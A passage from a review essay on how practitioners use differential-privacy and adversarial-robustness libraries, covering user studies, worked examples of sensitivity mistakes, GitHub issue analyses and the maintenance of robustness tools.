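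The main outcome would be the share of participants who produced a correctly defended model, out of all who started the task. The researchers would attack every model with their own program at r = 8. A model would pass if it met the accuracy requirement and its accuracy under attack was within, say, five points of an expert-trained reference model's. To count silent failures, the researchers would also ask participants, before giving them the results, whether their model was protected.

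A quiz and a satisfaction questionnaire would take another ten minutes and allow the result to be compared with those of existing studies. If the lesson raised quiz scores but not the number of correct defences, studies like the one of ADVEX would be little evidence of whether people can protect a model. If the added check raised the number of correct defences among people who had no lesson, the library's developers could prevent many of the mistakes without waiting for universities to change their courses.

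## Hands-on tests of differential-privacy tools

Researchers have run hands-on tests of tools for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change an output. Similar tests are missing for robustness libraries. Ngong and colleagues gave 24 practitioners an hour to publish statistics about a restaurant's visitors, then checked whether the results protected the visitors' privacy. Participants liked IBM's Diffprivlib best of the four libraries, but everyone who used it got two of the three tasks wrong, and the library gave no warning of the errors.

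### Four libraries, three tasks and one hour

All the participants lived in the United States and could analyse data in Python. The researchers used a short quiz and an interview to classify half of them as experts in differential privacy and half as novices. Three experts and three novices tested each library, and none of them had used it before. The researchers assigned libraries in the order people signed up, keeping experts and novices balanced. This is weaker than random assignment, but it seems unlikely to have produced the main result.

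The four libraries differ in how much they resemble the tools data scientists already use. Diffprivlib supplies noise functions that people can combine with Pandas, the standard Python library for tables. Tumult Analytics has commands modelled on those of Spark, a popular system for processing large datasets. PipelineDP, from OpenMined and Google, computes several statistics at once and has its own terms for settings. With OpenDP, which comes from a project based at Harvard, users build each calculation by chaining small parts together.

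Each row of the synthetic restaurant data was one visit, with a number identifying the visitor. Participants had to publish the number of visits on each weekday, the total time visitors spent on each weekday, and the average time. The total privacy budget was ε = 1.2, and participants chose everything else, including how to divide the budget among the tasks.

The participants had more help than most people get at work. Before starting, they read a handout on differential privacy and a tutorial for their library with runnable examples. During the hour they could use the official documentation and Google, but not sites such as Stack Overflow that might contain a finished solution. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens.

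### What they finished and what they protected

The researchers scored completion and correctness separately. A correct solution had to satisfy differential privacy and be about as accurate as the researchers' own solution. "Stuck points" in the table are moments when an error message or unexpected result stopped a participant's progress.

| Library | Tasks completed | Completed solutions that were correct | Stuck points | Stuck points resolved | Satisfaction (out of 100) |
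|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib | All three, by all six users | None on tasks 2 and 3 | 31 | 87% | 63.89 |
| Tumult Analytics | All three, by five of six users | All | 43 | 88% | 57.64 |
| PipelineDP | Most | Most | 54 | 70% | 54.51 |
| OpenDP | None of tasks 2 and 3 | All | 79 | 28% | 38.19 |

The five-in-six figure for Tumult Analytics comes from the library's makers, who give it as 83% in their summary of the paper by Ngong and colleagues. The makers have an interest in the result, but the figure is consistent with what the paper reports.

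Six people used each library for three tasks, so each library could have up to 18 correct solutions. Diffprivlib users produced at most six, as did OpenDP users, while Tumult Analytics users produced at least 15. The Diffprivlib users finished every task but protected only the count, and the OpenDP users ran out of time. Ngong and colleagues did no significance tests because the groups were so small, but the gap between none of six and five of six users succeeding on the second task is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.015, Fisher's exact test).

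OpenDP's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because its users completed only counts, the one task on which Diffprivlib users also made no sensitivity errors. Ngong and colleagues conclude that OpenDP's strict design effectively prevented violations of differential privacy. They may be right, but nobody in the study got far enough with OpenDP to test that. The evidence for Tumult Analytics is much better, because its users finished the tasks on which the others failed.

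OpenDP users needed nearly 30 minutes on average for the count, and Tumult Analytics users needed less than 15. By the third task, OpenDP users had almost no time left, so a longer session might have raised their completion rate.

### Noise for 60 minutes and a visitor who stays for 180

All six Diffprivlib users set the wrong sensitivity on the second and third tasks. Sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the result. For the number of visits, most people guess 1, and the researchers accepted that. For a total in minutes, someone has to set a maximum visit length and make sure no visit in the calculation exceeds it.

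An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose a participant divides the budget equally, so that each task gets ε = 0.4. The restaurant lets people keep a table for up to 180 minutes, but most leave within the hour, so the participant enters a sensitivity of 60. The program then draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale

60 / 0.4 = 150 minutes

One visitor, Anna, stayed for the full 180 minutes on Monday, so her visit moves Monday's total by 180. With noise of scale 150, a shift of that size can change the probability of a published figure by a factor of up to exp(180/150) = exp(1.2), or about 3.3. The participant believes the factor is at most exp(0.4), or about 1.5. In general,

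real ε = stated ε × (true sensitivity / sensitivity entered)

which here gives 0.4 × 180/60 = 1.2. A single statistic has used the budget for the whole exercise. If the average contains the same mistake, the three tasks together cost 0.4 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.8.

Suppose a colleague thinks it equally likely that Anna spent Monday's lunch break and most of the afternoon there or that she didn't go at all. The published total could make the colleague at most 60% sure of either possibility if the real ε is 0.4, and at most 77% sure if it is 1.2.

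The participant can fix this either by entering 180, which triples the noise, or by keeping 60 and shortening every longer visit to 60 minutes before adding them up. Shortening visits, called clipping, keeps the promise to Anna but makes the total too low. The better choice depends on how many people stay longer than an hour.

The mistake is hard to notice because it makes the result more accurate. The average error of Laplace noise equals its scale, so the wrong version is off by about 150 minutes and the correct one by about 450. If Monday's total is 20,000 minutes, these are errors of 0.75% and 2.25%. A developer who compared the two versions only by the accuracy of their output would choose the wrong one.

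Ngong and colleagues report that all six participants calculated their results in Pandas first and used Diffprivlib only to add noise. Diffprivlib therefore could not catch the mistake. A noise function that receives the number 20,000 and a sensitivity of 60, but not the individual visits, cannot check whether somebody stayed for three hours. Diffprivlib does issue a "privacy leakage warning" in some other situations, such as when users let it take limits from the data. The paper credits these warnings with helping participants complete the tasks correctly, but that can be true only of the count.

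The other three libraries require users to put their data in a special wrapper, and they raise an error if an operation would break the privacy guarantee. Tumult Analytics also adjusts the noise to the budget automatically. One expert using it got stuck looking for where to enter the sensitivity. Diffprivlib users can easily find where to enter it, but the library accepts any number, including a wrong one.

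### Why nobody noticed

Participants got stuck 207 times, at six kinds of stuck point, and recovered 125 times. Trouble with the documentation accounted for 65 cases and trouble with the library's functions or error messages for 58, and participants recovered in about half of each. Only four of the 207 cases came from misunderstanding differential privacy itself, but the count leaves out errors that didn't stop participants from continuing, such as the wrong sensitivity, which six people set on two tasks each. Diffprivlib had the fewest stuck points of the four libraries.

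Participants also struggled to judge their results. They resolved only 4 of the 18 cases in which a result looked unexpected, the lowest rate for any kind of problem. Differential privacy deliberately adds noise, so an odd number may come from the protection itself or from a bug. One expert using PipelineDP labelled the weekdays with text instead of whole numbers, and the program returned all zeros. The expert didn't notice the mistake and said afterwards that "the result is very noisy". This error was safer than one that leaks private data, because it only ruined the statistics.

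Experts in differential privacy resolved only a slightly larger share of their stuck points than novices did, 67 of 105 (64%) compared with 58 of 102 (57%). Experts spent longer on the second task because they thought about the settings, which novices mostly left as they were. Some of the three experts using Diffprivlib felt uneasy about the sensitivity, but none got it right. *DPrivBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about differential privacy, calls designing differentially private algorithms error-prone even for researchers in the field.

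One of these experts checked how many visitors came more than once on the same day, found that few did, and decided "we can just set the sensitivity to one". This would be sensible in ordinary data analysis, but it violates differential privacy, because the guarantee has to cover those few visitors too and the expert had learned about them from the data that needed protecting. For a total in minutes, a sensitivity of one would also be correct only if nobody stayed longer than a minute. With that setting, the real ε in the example above would be 72.

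Ngong and colleagues asked four questions about differential privacy before and after the session. Diffprivlib users improved most, from 15 correct answers to 20 out of a possible 24. They had either learned facts such as which ε gives stronger privacy and how budgets add up, or remembered them from the handout. But none of the questions covered sensitivity, and the same group got every total and every average wrong.

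Participants were more satisfied with the tools that helped them complete more tasks. Besides collecting the scores in the table, the researchers asked how likely participants were to recommend the library they used. Among Diffprivlib users, enthusiasts outnumbered critics by two. Among the six OpenDP users, critics outnumbered enthusiasts by four. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Ngong and colleagues suggested that satisfaction might be "a good proxy for understanding the effectiveness" of such tools. The published version rightly omits this suggestion, because the study's data contradict it if effectiveness includes protecting people's privacy.

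The researchers describe the satisfaction scores as System Usability Scale scores, but their questionnaire added two statements about learning differential privacy to the standard ten, and the published averages fit a calculation over all twelve. This has little or no effect on the ranking of the four libraries, but the score of 63.89 isn't strictly comparable with those of the cryptography libraries that Acar and colleagues tested.

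It is unclear how far these numbers generalise. If six out of six people fail, the true failure rate could still be as low as about 54%. Participants also had a tutorial written by the researchers, which all 12 experts and nine of the 12 novices said helped, so people who have only the official documentation may do worse. But participants had only one hour and no colleagues to ask, whereas a company publishing real statistics would presumably take longer and might have someone check the code.

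### What people trust when they trust a library

Diffprivlib users had some reason to assume that the library would protect privacy. Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) examined such assumptions in *I inherently just trust that it works*. They interviewed five developers of differential-privacy libraries about their design decisions, then watched 17 data analysts use either Diffprivlib or OpenDP. The analysts were interested in privacy but had little experience of programming it. Both groups drew diagrams of how they thought a library works so that the researchers could compare the developers' understanding with the users'. Practitioners also drew diagrams in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues.

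Song and colleagues chose these two libraries because their designs differ sharply. Diffprivlib imitates NumPy and scikit-learn, which nearly every data scientist knows. OpenDP has two kinds of building block, which the user chains together. A "transformation" prepares or summarises the data, for example by shortening long visits and adding them up, and a "measurement" adds the noise. At each step, the library calculates how much one person could still change the result. In the restaurant example, the user would have to state the limit of 180 minutes before OpenDP could form the total, and the correct amount of noise would be based on that limit.

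OpenDP was the one library built around the concept that people misunderstood. Its design is an elegant way to prevent the mistake that all the Diffprivlib users made, but it has little in common with how an analyst thinks about a sum. In the Vermont study by Ngong and colleagues, one OpenDP user, an expert in differential privacy, called the symbol that joins two blocks "that little stream operator thingy". OpenDP's error messages came from its underlying language, Rust, which the Python users couldn't read.

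Song and colleagues found that with both libraries, users' mental models still differed from the developers', especially among users with less experience of differential privacy. These less experienced users changed their diagrams the most during the session, so they were learning something. The researchers recommend error messages that explain unexpected violations, visualisations of how results vary from run to run, and more emphasis on accuracy, which analysts already care about.

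Trust came from the library's open code, ease of use, clear documentation and institutional backing. These are all reasonable signs that the developers worked carefully. But ease of use and clear documentation, which participants also praised in Diffprivlib, don't show whether the user has entered the right sensitivity, so the published total may be untrustworthy even if the noise function works correctly.

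The libraries themselves can also contain errors. Ngong and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Casacuberta and others whose title reports "widespread underestimation of sensitivity" in differential-privacy libraries. Computers round numbers as they add them, so one person can sometimes change a computed sum by more than the textbook formula allows. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes an audit of a range of libraries, including Diffprivlib, Opacus and PipelineDP, that found bugs, though none in Google's building-block library. Finding such bugs is a job for specialists, and practitioners can do little about them except install updates. They are, however, responsible for the sensitivity they enter by hand.

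### Choosing limits without looking at the data

A graphical tool can at least prompt users for the right information in the right order. DP Creator, from the same project as OpenDP, uses forms and menus to guide people who don't program through releasing statistics. For *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023), Sarathy, Song and colleagues watched 19 practitioners who weren't experts in differential privacy use a prototype and interviewed them as they worked. The participants were people who deposit research data in archives, manage those archives or analyse the archived data.

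The list of things a user has to decide is long even with the tool's help:

- whether the data are suitable at all, which includes checking that each row describes one person
- whether the people in the data are a random sample, and from how large a population
- ε and δ, and how much of the budget to leave for later users
- the lowest and highest value of each numerical variable
- how to divide the budget among the statistics

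DP Creator users state how sensitive their data are under their organisation's rules, and the tool uses this to suggest a value of ε. If disclosure could cause material harm, the suggested values are ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. This helps because many people who couldn't choose an ε do know how their university classifies a dataset. But Sarathy and colleagues, some of whom helped design the tool, note that the link between classification and ε was their own decision and that experts have not agreed on it.

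The limits on each variable can't come from a rulebook in the same way. For a person's age, Sarathy and colleagues suggest 0 to 110, from general knowledge. A user who looks at the data and enters 5 to 96 has leaked information, because 96 may be the age of exactly one person, and the limit would be different without her. The range also affects accuracy, since too wide a range adds noise and too narrow a range distorts the result. A data scientist would normally choose the range in a few seconds by looking at a histogram, but with differential privacy she has to choose it before seeing any of the data.

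Participants struggled to understand the reasons for these decisions and their consequences. They also had trouble working without the raw data, and they worried about new responsibilities, such as choosing the privacy level. They liked opening sensitive data to the public but doubted that the tool would suit exploratory research or repeating someone else's study. These findings are mostly about how people experienced the tool, so they complement the Vermont results but don't confirm them. They do help explain why the expert set the sensitivity after counting repeat visitors, since data scientists normally look at the data first.

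There is better-controlled evidence that pictures help with one of these decisions, choosing ε. *SoK: Usability Studies in Differential Privacy* (Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ViP, a tool with sliders that show how the accuracy of a result and the risk to individuals change with ε. Sixteen clinical researchers with statistical training chose values of ε both with ViP and with a spreadsheet. They read the uncertainty in the results more accurately with ViP and chose values that fitted their goals better. Since every participant used both tools, differences between people can't explain the improvement.

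Examples from other deployments might also help. Participants in the Vermont study disagreed about how well they had protected the restaurant's visitors. One user of Tumult Analytics called the protection "very strong", while another thought ε should be much lower. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, showed 16 people who work with differential privacy a catalogue of 21 real uses of it. These practitioners were enthusiastic and expected the catalogue to help them judge earlier deployments and plan new ones. The restaurant could use a catalogue like this to find which ε others have chosen for similar data, but not to find how long a visitor may stay.

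### A graphical tool that writes the code

DP Wizard, a newer tool from the OpenDP project, takes the choices a user makes in on-screen forms and writes a Python notebook that carries them out with OpenDP. The user can then edit the notebook, so the tool may avoid the difficulties that stopped people in the Vermont study. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?*, tested it with 18 people. Six were experts in differential privacy, and most of the others were graduate students in computer science or data science, so few were practitioners in the sense used here.

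The data again described restaurant visits. Participants first used the forms to publish the average and median time spent there on each day, with ε = 1. Then, in the notebook, they had to change ε to 0.5 and replace the statistic with a total.

All 18 participants finished, in 23 minutes on average. The first task, which included finding their way around the forms, took just under eight minutes. OpenDP users in the earlier study needed nearly half an hour for a count, and none completed a total. DP Wizard very likely helped, but we can't tell exactly how much from these times, because the people, the tasks and the version of OpenDP were different, and the new study had no group working without the forms.

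| What participants did or considered | Number out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Chose the right columns, statistic and grouping | 18 |
| Thought about ε | 18 |
| Felt confident about changing the code | 14 |
| Thought about limits on the values | 12 |
| Set the limit on visits per person correctly | 5 |
| Could tell whether their changed analysis was correct | 4 |
| Thought about the cost of publishing several results | 2 |

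The fifth row matters most. A visitor's influence on the data depends on both the length and number of their visits, so DP Wizard asks for a contribution bound, the largest number of rows that one person can account for. Suppose a user enters 1, and a regular customer eats there on all seven days. Each of the customer's seven rows is protected at ε = 1, but the customer's total privacy loss can reach ε = 7. This raises the factor exp(ε) from about 2.7 to about 1,100.

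Thirteen of the 18 participants got this bound wrong. A bound that is too high only adds unnecessary noise, but one that is too low weakens the protection unless the program discards the extra visits. Dibia, Lu and colleagues don't report whether the wrong bounds were too high or too low, so anywhere from none to 13 of the participants could have left regular customers with weaker protection.

They nevertheless conclude that all 18 participants "correctly completed the study tasks", in contrast to earlier studies of programming libraries. This is surprising because their own criteria for a correct solution include appropriate privacy settings, and no more than five participants can have met those criteria. Ngong and colleagues, largely the same research group, had carefully distinguished completing the tasks from protecting privacy, but this conclusion does not.

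The older study isn't entirely strict on this point either. It defines differential privacy in terms of one person's data but accepts a sensitivity of 1 for the number of visits, which is right if each visitor comes once. A customer who comes every weekday changes five counts, so the task's ε of 0.4 is really 2 for that customer. A checklist for future studies should therefore state whether the defence is meant to protect a single visit or all of a person's visits.

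Only two participants thought about publishing several results. Publishing the average with ε = 1 and then the median with ε = 1 would have used a total of ε = 2. The tool makes it easy to use up the privacy budget this way, because a second statistic is quick to produce (the median took about two minutes).

Ten participants had only the private data, and eight also received a synthetic copy with the same columns. Such a copy would let people look at histograms and test their code without learning anything about real visitors, which the users of DP Creator missed being able to do. The paper doesn't compare the two groups, and the comparison would have been weak with so few people. A larger study could usefully make it.

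Fifteen of the 18 participants wanted sensible default parameter settings, and ten wanted better explanations of what the settings meant. A tool could reasonably propose ε = 1 to everybody, but it can't set a default for how many times a person can visit a restaurant in a week, because that depends on the restaurant. The best a tool can do is ask in plain words, for example "How many rows could one person have in this file?", and then discard each person's rows beyond that number, so that a wrong answer reduces accuracy rather than privacy.

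### No test of private model training

All of these results concern counts, sums, averages and medians. Ngong and colleagues left out libraries that train models, such as Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy, because they wanted four tools that could do the same tasks. Those libraries are the relevant ones for the data scientist at the lender, who wants to keep borrowers' details from leaking out of a credit model.

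A review by Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that this gap extends beyond one study. They searched four databases in July 2024, screened 757 papers and kept 27, most of which deal with how to explain differential privacy to the public. Seven tested or discussed tools with 8 to 24 technical users each, and none of the seven appears to have asked anyone to train a private model. The closest study examined what would make people accept privacy-preserving machine learning, but it had no working tool. They recommend that libraries always check for violations and raise an error, even though strict checking made users less satisfied. They also note that nobody had studied whether setting parameters automatically makes tools easier to use.

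Probably only some of the lessons carry over to private training. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* explains that Opacus handles the individual records at every training step. Opacus therefore doesn't depend on a sensitivity that someone has worked out elsewhere, so the mistake that all the Diffprivlib users made should be much rarer.

The two mistakes that were common with DP Wizard are more worrying. If one borrower has four loans and each is a separate record, a model trained with ε = 2 per record gives that borrower a guarantee of only about ε = 8, and δ grows as well. Data scientists also usually train a model several times with different settings and keep the best, and twenty runs at ε = 2 can add up to as much as ε = 40. Neither mistake would be visible in the finished model. No one knows how often practitioners make these mistakes when training models, but a study like the one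 in Vermont could find out using a small model that trains in minutes.

These results are harder to apply to adversarial training. The perturbation bound in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) resembles the sensitivity in Diffprivlib in that the user has to supply a number in the units of the data, and the program will run even if that number is wrong. Practitioners who get the sensitivity wrong would probably get the perturbation bound wrong sometimes too. But a failure rate measured on restaurant totals can't be used to estimate the rate for image classifiers. Adversarial training also has the advantage that a developer can test her own model by attacking it, provided the attack is a good one. The restaurant owner has only a noisy total, which looks much the same whether or not it protects Anna.

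## What issue trackers and code repositories show

The hands-on tests lasted hours at most and involved a few dozen people. Far more developers have used the same libraries in their own projects, and some have publicly reported problems. Most open-source libraries have an issue tracker, where anyone can report a fault or ask for help, and a repository that records every change to the code. Unlike in an experiment, nobody assigns the tasks or tools, or checks whether the person who wrote an issue ended up with any protection. But these records cover years of real projects and include problems that a well-run test removes in advance, such as a library that won't install.

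### Turning issues into counts

Mahankali and Hallett (2026), in *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, analysed 2,021 GitHub issues opened between January 2020 and March 2025. They started with categories from an earlier study of cryptography libraries and added others as they read, ending with 14. Two researchers independently coded 200 randomly chosen issues and wrote rules for the cases they disagreed on. For example, "API misuse" requires a specific wrong parameter or method call, and general questions about usage go into another category. They tried the rules on 100 more issues. Mahankali then coded the remaining 1,721, and the second researcher recoded 100 of those. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.87).

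Even with such close agreement, the rules can misclassify issues. One issue under API misuse reports that a function returns its lower limit for large datasets because an integer overflows, which sounds like a fault in the library. The small categories look unreliable too. For four of the 14, the paper's example comes from a library that has no issues of that kind in the paper's own table.

### What people ask about differential-privacy libraries

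API misuse accounts for 31.5% of the issues, requests for example code for 16.7% and questions about how to use a feature for 14.1%. However, 1,387 of the 2,021 issues come from a single library, PySyft, a broad framework for working with data that other people hold. Differential privacy is only one part of PySyft, so some of its issues concern other things, such as a request for an example of how to train a neural network. The percentages can be recalculated without PySyft from the published counts.

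| Category | All five libraries (2,021 issues) | PySyft (1,387) | The other four (634) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API misuse | 31.5% | 38.7% | 15.8% |
| Requests for example code | 16.7% | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| How to use a feature | 14.1% | 11.8% | 18.9% |
| Missing documentation | 7.1% | 5.1% | 11.4% |
| Privacy parameters | 0.9% | 0.2% | 2.5% |

Without PySyft, the share of API misuse halves and its rank drops from first to third. The last column also relies heavily on one library, though on a smaller scale, since OpenDP supplies 469 of its 634 issues. The share of misuse ranges from 14.1% for OpenDP to 38.7% for PySyft, so no single figure describes all differential-privacy libraries.

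Mahankali and Hallett also report that the mix of problems differs significantly between every pair of libraries. PySyft and OpenDP clearly do differ. For the IBM and Google libraries, which have only 31 and 35 issues, the paper gives a p-value of 0.037, but a chi-square test on the published counts gives about 0.35, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper mainly contrasts differential privacy libraries with cryptography libraries, and concludes that the two need different designs. It puts API misuse at 14.2% for cryptography libraries and installation problems at 22.1%, compared with 0.2% for differential privacy. The cryptography data come from *Usability Smells*, in which Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019) coded 2,317 relevant questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But the table in that study lists 25 cases of API misuse (about 1%)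 and 447 installation problems (about 19%), which doesn't match the later paper's figures.

The original numbers would make the contrast in misuse even larger, but much of it may come from how researchers classified the problems. Patnaik and colleagues put about 13% of their questions in a separate category for people who posted code that looked right and asked why it failed. Another researcher might have classified many of these as misuse. OpenSSL also accounts for 80% of their questions, so the comparison is largely between OpenSSL on Stack Overflow and PySyft on GitHub. People use the two sites for different purposes, which alone could change the mix of problems.

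Only 19 of the 2,021 issues concern privacy parameters such as ε or the sensitivity. In the hands-on tests, everyone who used Diffprivlib set the wrong sensitivity on two tasks, so the low count can't mean that people find these settings easy. A wrong sensitivity produces no error message to report. Mahankali and Hallett warn that people tend to use trackers to report specific, fixable faults rather than to ask conceptual questions, and they excluded issues that were mainly about theory.

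One Diffprivlib user did notice that the accuracy of a private model seemed unrelated to ε, even for values up to ten million, at which point the privacy guarantee is meaningless. Unusually, this user had a three-year-old example notebook with saved results to compare against, and the new results didn't match. Mahankali and Hallett treat the report as a sign that the user didn't understand differential privacy. The example or the library could equally have stopped working properly, and it's often impossible to tell from the text of an issue which explanation is right.

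### Which robustness tools are still maintained

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Joshua Owotogbe and colleagues studied whether anyone still maintains the tools for testing and improving robustness. They took 11 tools from an earlier comparison and added 17 from GitHub after checking 334 candidates by hand, for a total of 28.

The study classed a tool as active if its main line of code had received at least one change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it, which makes a repository read-only. Of the five, only ART has any defences, according to the study's inventory. The collection covers only Python tools hosted on GitHub, and it may miss little-known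 ones. Still, a practitioner who wanted a maintained defence library had very little choice.

The 180-day rule is easy to repeat and needs no judgement about what counts as maintenance, but it is strict. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received changes earlier in 2025. A finished tool may need no changes for a long time, and its developers may be working on a branch that the rule doesn't cover. Someone with a working installation can keep using an inactive tool for years if they keep the same versions of everything. The rule can also be too lenient, since correcting one spelling mistake would make a neglected tool active. ART is active, yet its closed issues had stayed open for an average of 173 days, so a user who needs help may wait months.

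The researchers also estimated how long a tool lasts before it becomes inactive. They couldn't simply average the lifetimes, because the active tools hadn't finished theirs. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts an active tool for as long as researchers have observed it and then drops it from the calculation. The estimated share of tools still active at age t is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages tᵢ up to t at which a tool became inactive

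Here nᵢ is the number of tools under observation just before age tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that became inactive at that age. Suppose four tools became inactive after 1, 2, 4 and 5 years, and a fifth is 3 years old and still active. The estimated share still active falls to 4/5 after one year and to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 after two. The fifth tool leaves observation at three years, so two tools remain. One of these becomes inactive at four years, and the share falls to 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10. The median is the age at which the share first reaches one half or less, which is four years in this example. Leaving out the active tool would have given a median of two years.

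For the 27 tools that weren't archived, the estimated median was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. The paper also gives a median of 34.7 months. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the shorter one is probably counted to the last change rather than to the end of the waiting period. Either way, a company that builds its testing around a typical tool will probably have to maintain that tool itself within a few years.

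### How an old dependency stops a user

CleverHans, a library mainly for attacking models to test them, has more than 6,400 stars (public bookmarks) on GitHub, the most of any of the 28 tools. It was inactive in January 2026 and had last been changed in 2023. A practitioner choosing a library by popularity would probably start with it.

CleverHans depends on a machine-learning framework such as TensorFlow, which changed a great deal between its first and second versions. According to CleverHans's page on SourceForge, releases up to 3.1.0 work with TensorFlow 1, and releases from 4.0.0 onwards work with TensorFlow 2, PyTorch and JAX. Tutorials for the old release stayed online. Someone who follows one today with a current version of TensorFlow may get an error in the first few lines, saying that TensorFlow has no attribute "GraphKeys". The error occurs because TensorFlow 2 moved that part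 of TensorFlow 1, but nothing in the message indicates that the two libraries are incompatible.

In a GitHub issue headed *ERROR*, a user listed two set-ups, one with Python 3.6 and one with Python 3.11, said they couldn't load the attacks, and asked which versions of the other libraries work with CleverHans 3.1.0. In a Stack Overflow question, *problems installing using cleverhans library*, a user called manuel described trying CleverHans 3.0.1 with five versions of TensorFlow and getting a different error each time. An archived copy of the question shows no answers.

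A programmer named Muldal recorded version limits in another project's list of requirements, which called for TensorFlow at least 1.15 but below 2, and CleverHans between 3.0.1 and 3.1.0. But manuel had tried TensorFlow 1.15 with CleverHans 3.0.1, which fits those limits, so something else must have been wrong too, perhaps the version of Python or of another library. A user has to find a set of versions that all work together. The copy of CleverHans's introductory page on Ecosyste.ms lists one tested set, with Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, but these are all years old.

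The data scientist at the lender could keep a second, older installation just for CleverHans, but her model may not load there. She could also rewrite the attack herself or skip the test. Skipping the test is the easiest and most dangerous choice, because a silent failure would stay hidden.

The break came from a release that dropped TensorFlow 1 while people were still developing the library, so inactivity alone didn't cause it. But inactivity makes such problems permanent, because nobody will adapt the library when a framework changes again. Where maintainers are active, many repairs are quick. Owotogbe and colleagues found a median of just under five days for records that mention programming interfaces, though a few very slow cases raise the average to 54 days.

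### Security discussions in AI projects

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied AI projects in general, not just security libraries. A project's supply chain is everything it takes from others, such as packages, trained models and datasets. The researchers collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from the GitHub projects that its models link to.

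Searching for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of the security discussions, because developers often describe a security problem without calling it one. The researchers therefore labelled 723 discussions by hand and used them to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise the rest. They tested it on 100 random discussions that contained none of the search words. Eighteen of these concerned security, so a program that always answered "not security" would be right 82% of the time. The researchers therefore relied on the Matthews correlation coefficient rather than accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the text. DistilBERT scored 0.79, compared with 0.48 for the best of the larger language models they tried.

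The search and the classifier together produced 312,868 security discussions, about 14% of the total. In a sample that the researchers read, 13.3% did not concern security, which would be roughly 42,000 across the whole set. The definition of security is also very broad, and includes accidents that make a system unavailable, so a crash caused by an unrecognised file type counts. Such conflicts between files, frameworks and hardware were the most common type of problem. The 312,868 discussions therefore don't show how many attacks or vulnerabilities developers encountered. Only 320 of them cited an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

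The researchers then coded 753 discussions by hand, recording the problems and any proposed solutions. One discussion could contain several of each.

| Area | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Solutions were least common for problems with models and data. Developers could replace a package that had a known flaw, or switch to safetensors from file formats that can contain hidden programs, which were the subject of 85 of the reports. But when a model leaked training data or produced harmful output, they mostly rewrote the prompt or added a filter without changing the model. The few solutions for data included removing names from medical texts before training.

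The columns don't match one to one, because a software fix can solve a model problem. In one discussion, developers proposed stricter input checks against images that an attacker could craft to change content when a program shrank them. But the gap is too wide for such cases to explain fully.

The table probably makes problems with models look more common than they are in the full set, because it adds together the discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub without weighting them. Nguyen and colleagues chose 368 discussions from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, enough to estimate a share on either site to within about five percentage points. Hugging Face therefore supplies 49% of the sample but less than 3% of the full set. Like Mink and colleagues, the researchers didn't calculate a kappa, which matters more here because they report how often each problem occurs.

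Nguyen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and defences against membership inference have yet to become accessible tools for industry. This is a little too strong, since ART has been available since 2018. But it fits what Mink and colleagues heard from practitioners, who wanted ready-made tools and didn't know that any existed. Text generation was also the most common task among the projects Nguyen and colleagues sampled, and the adversarial training used on image classifiers is rarely the obvious remedy there. The sample provides little evidence about companies that, like the lender, train a model on their own tables and discuss its problems privately.

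### The problems nobody reports

A problem reaches a tracker only if a developer tries the tool, notices that something is wrong and decides to report it publicly. Suppose 200 developers fail to install a robustness library, and another 200 train a model with the wrong perturbation bound. Everyone in the first group notices, and one in five opens an issue, which makes 40 issues. If 1% of the second group notice and one in five of those opens an issue, the expected number is 0.4. The two problems are equally common, but the first would appear in the tracker a hundred times as often. Developers who never looked for a library, like most of those in the interviews, don't appear at all.

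A library with few issues isn't necessarily easy to use safely. Diffprivlib had 31 issues in the period that Mahankali and Hallett studied, while OpenDP had 469. But in the hands-on tests, Diffprivlib users made the most errors that weakened privacy, even though they got stuck least often.

People who write issues aren't a random sample of users. Maintainers open many issues, including some in which OpenDP's developers plan better error messages. Projects also differ in where they tell users to ask for help. CleverHans sends them to Stack Overflow and reserves its tracker for bugs and new features, whereas Foolbox invites questions as GitHub issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page. Counting usage questions in the trackers would therefore make Foolbox look more confusing than CleverHans even if its users had no more trouble.

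These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people used a library without posting anything. The 637 cases of API misuse could come from a small or large share of users. Trackers are good evidence that a problem occurs in practice, and they are probably better evidence than a short test for problems that stop people from working, such as incompatible versions.

Studying published code would avoid part of this bias, because silent mistakes remain in the code even if nobody notices them. The analysis of Android apps that Acar and colleagues cite worked this way. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that future studies identify projects that import robustness tools and record which functions they use. Researchers could then check whether each project's perturbation bound fits the range of its data. They would often have to run the code, because another part of the program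 may scale the data.

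## Developers of language-model applications and the use of coding assistants

Developers who build on someone else's language model usually reach it through an API and can't retrain it, so they can't use adversarial training or private training. They have to protect the application around the model instead. They can filter the model's inputs and outputs, limit what the model may do, and separate trusted from untrusted text.

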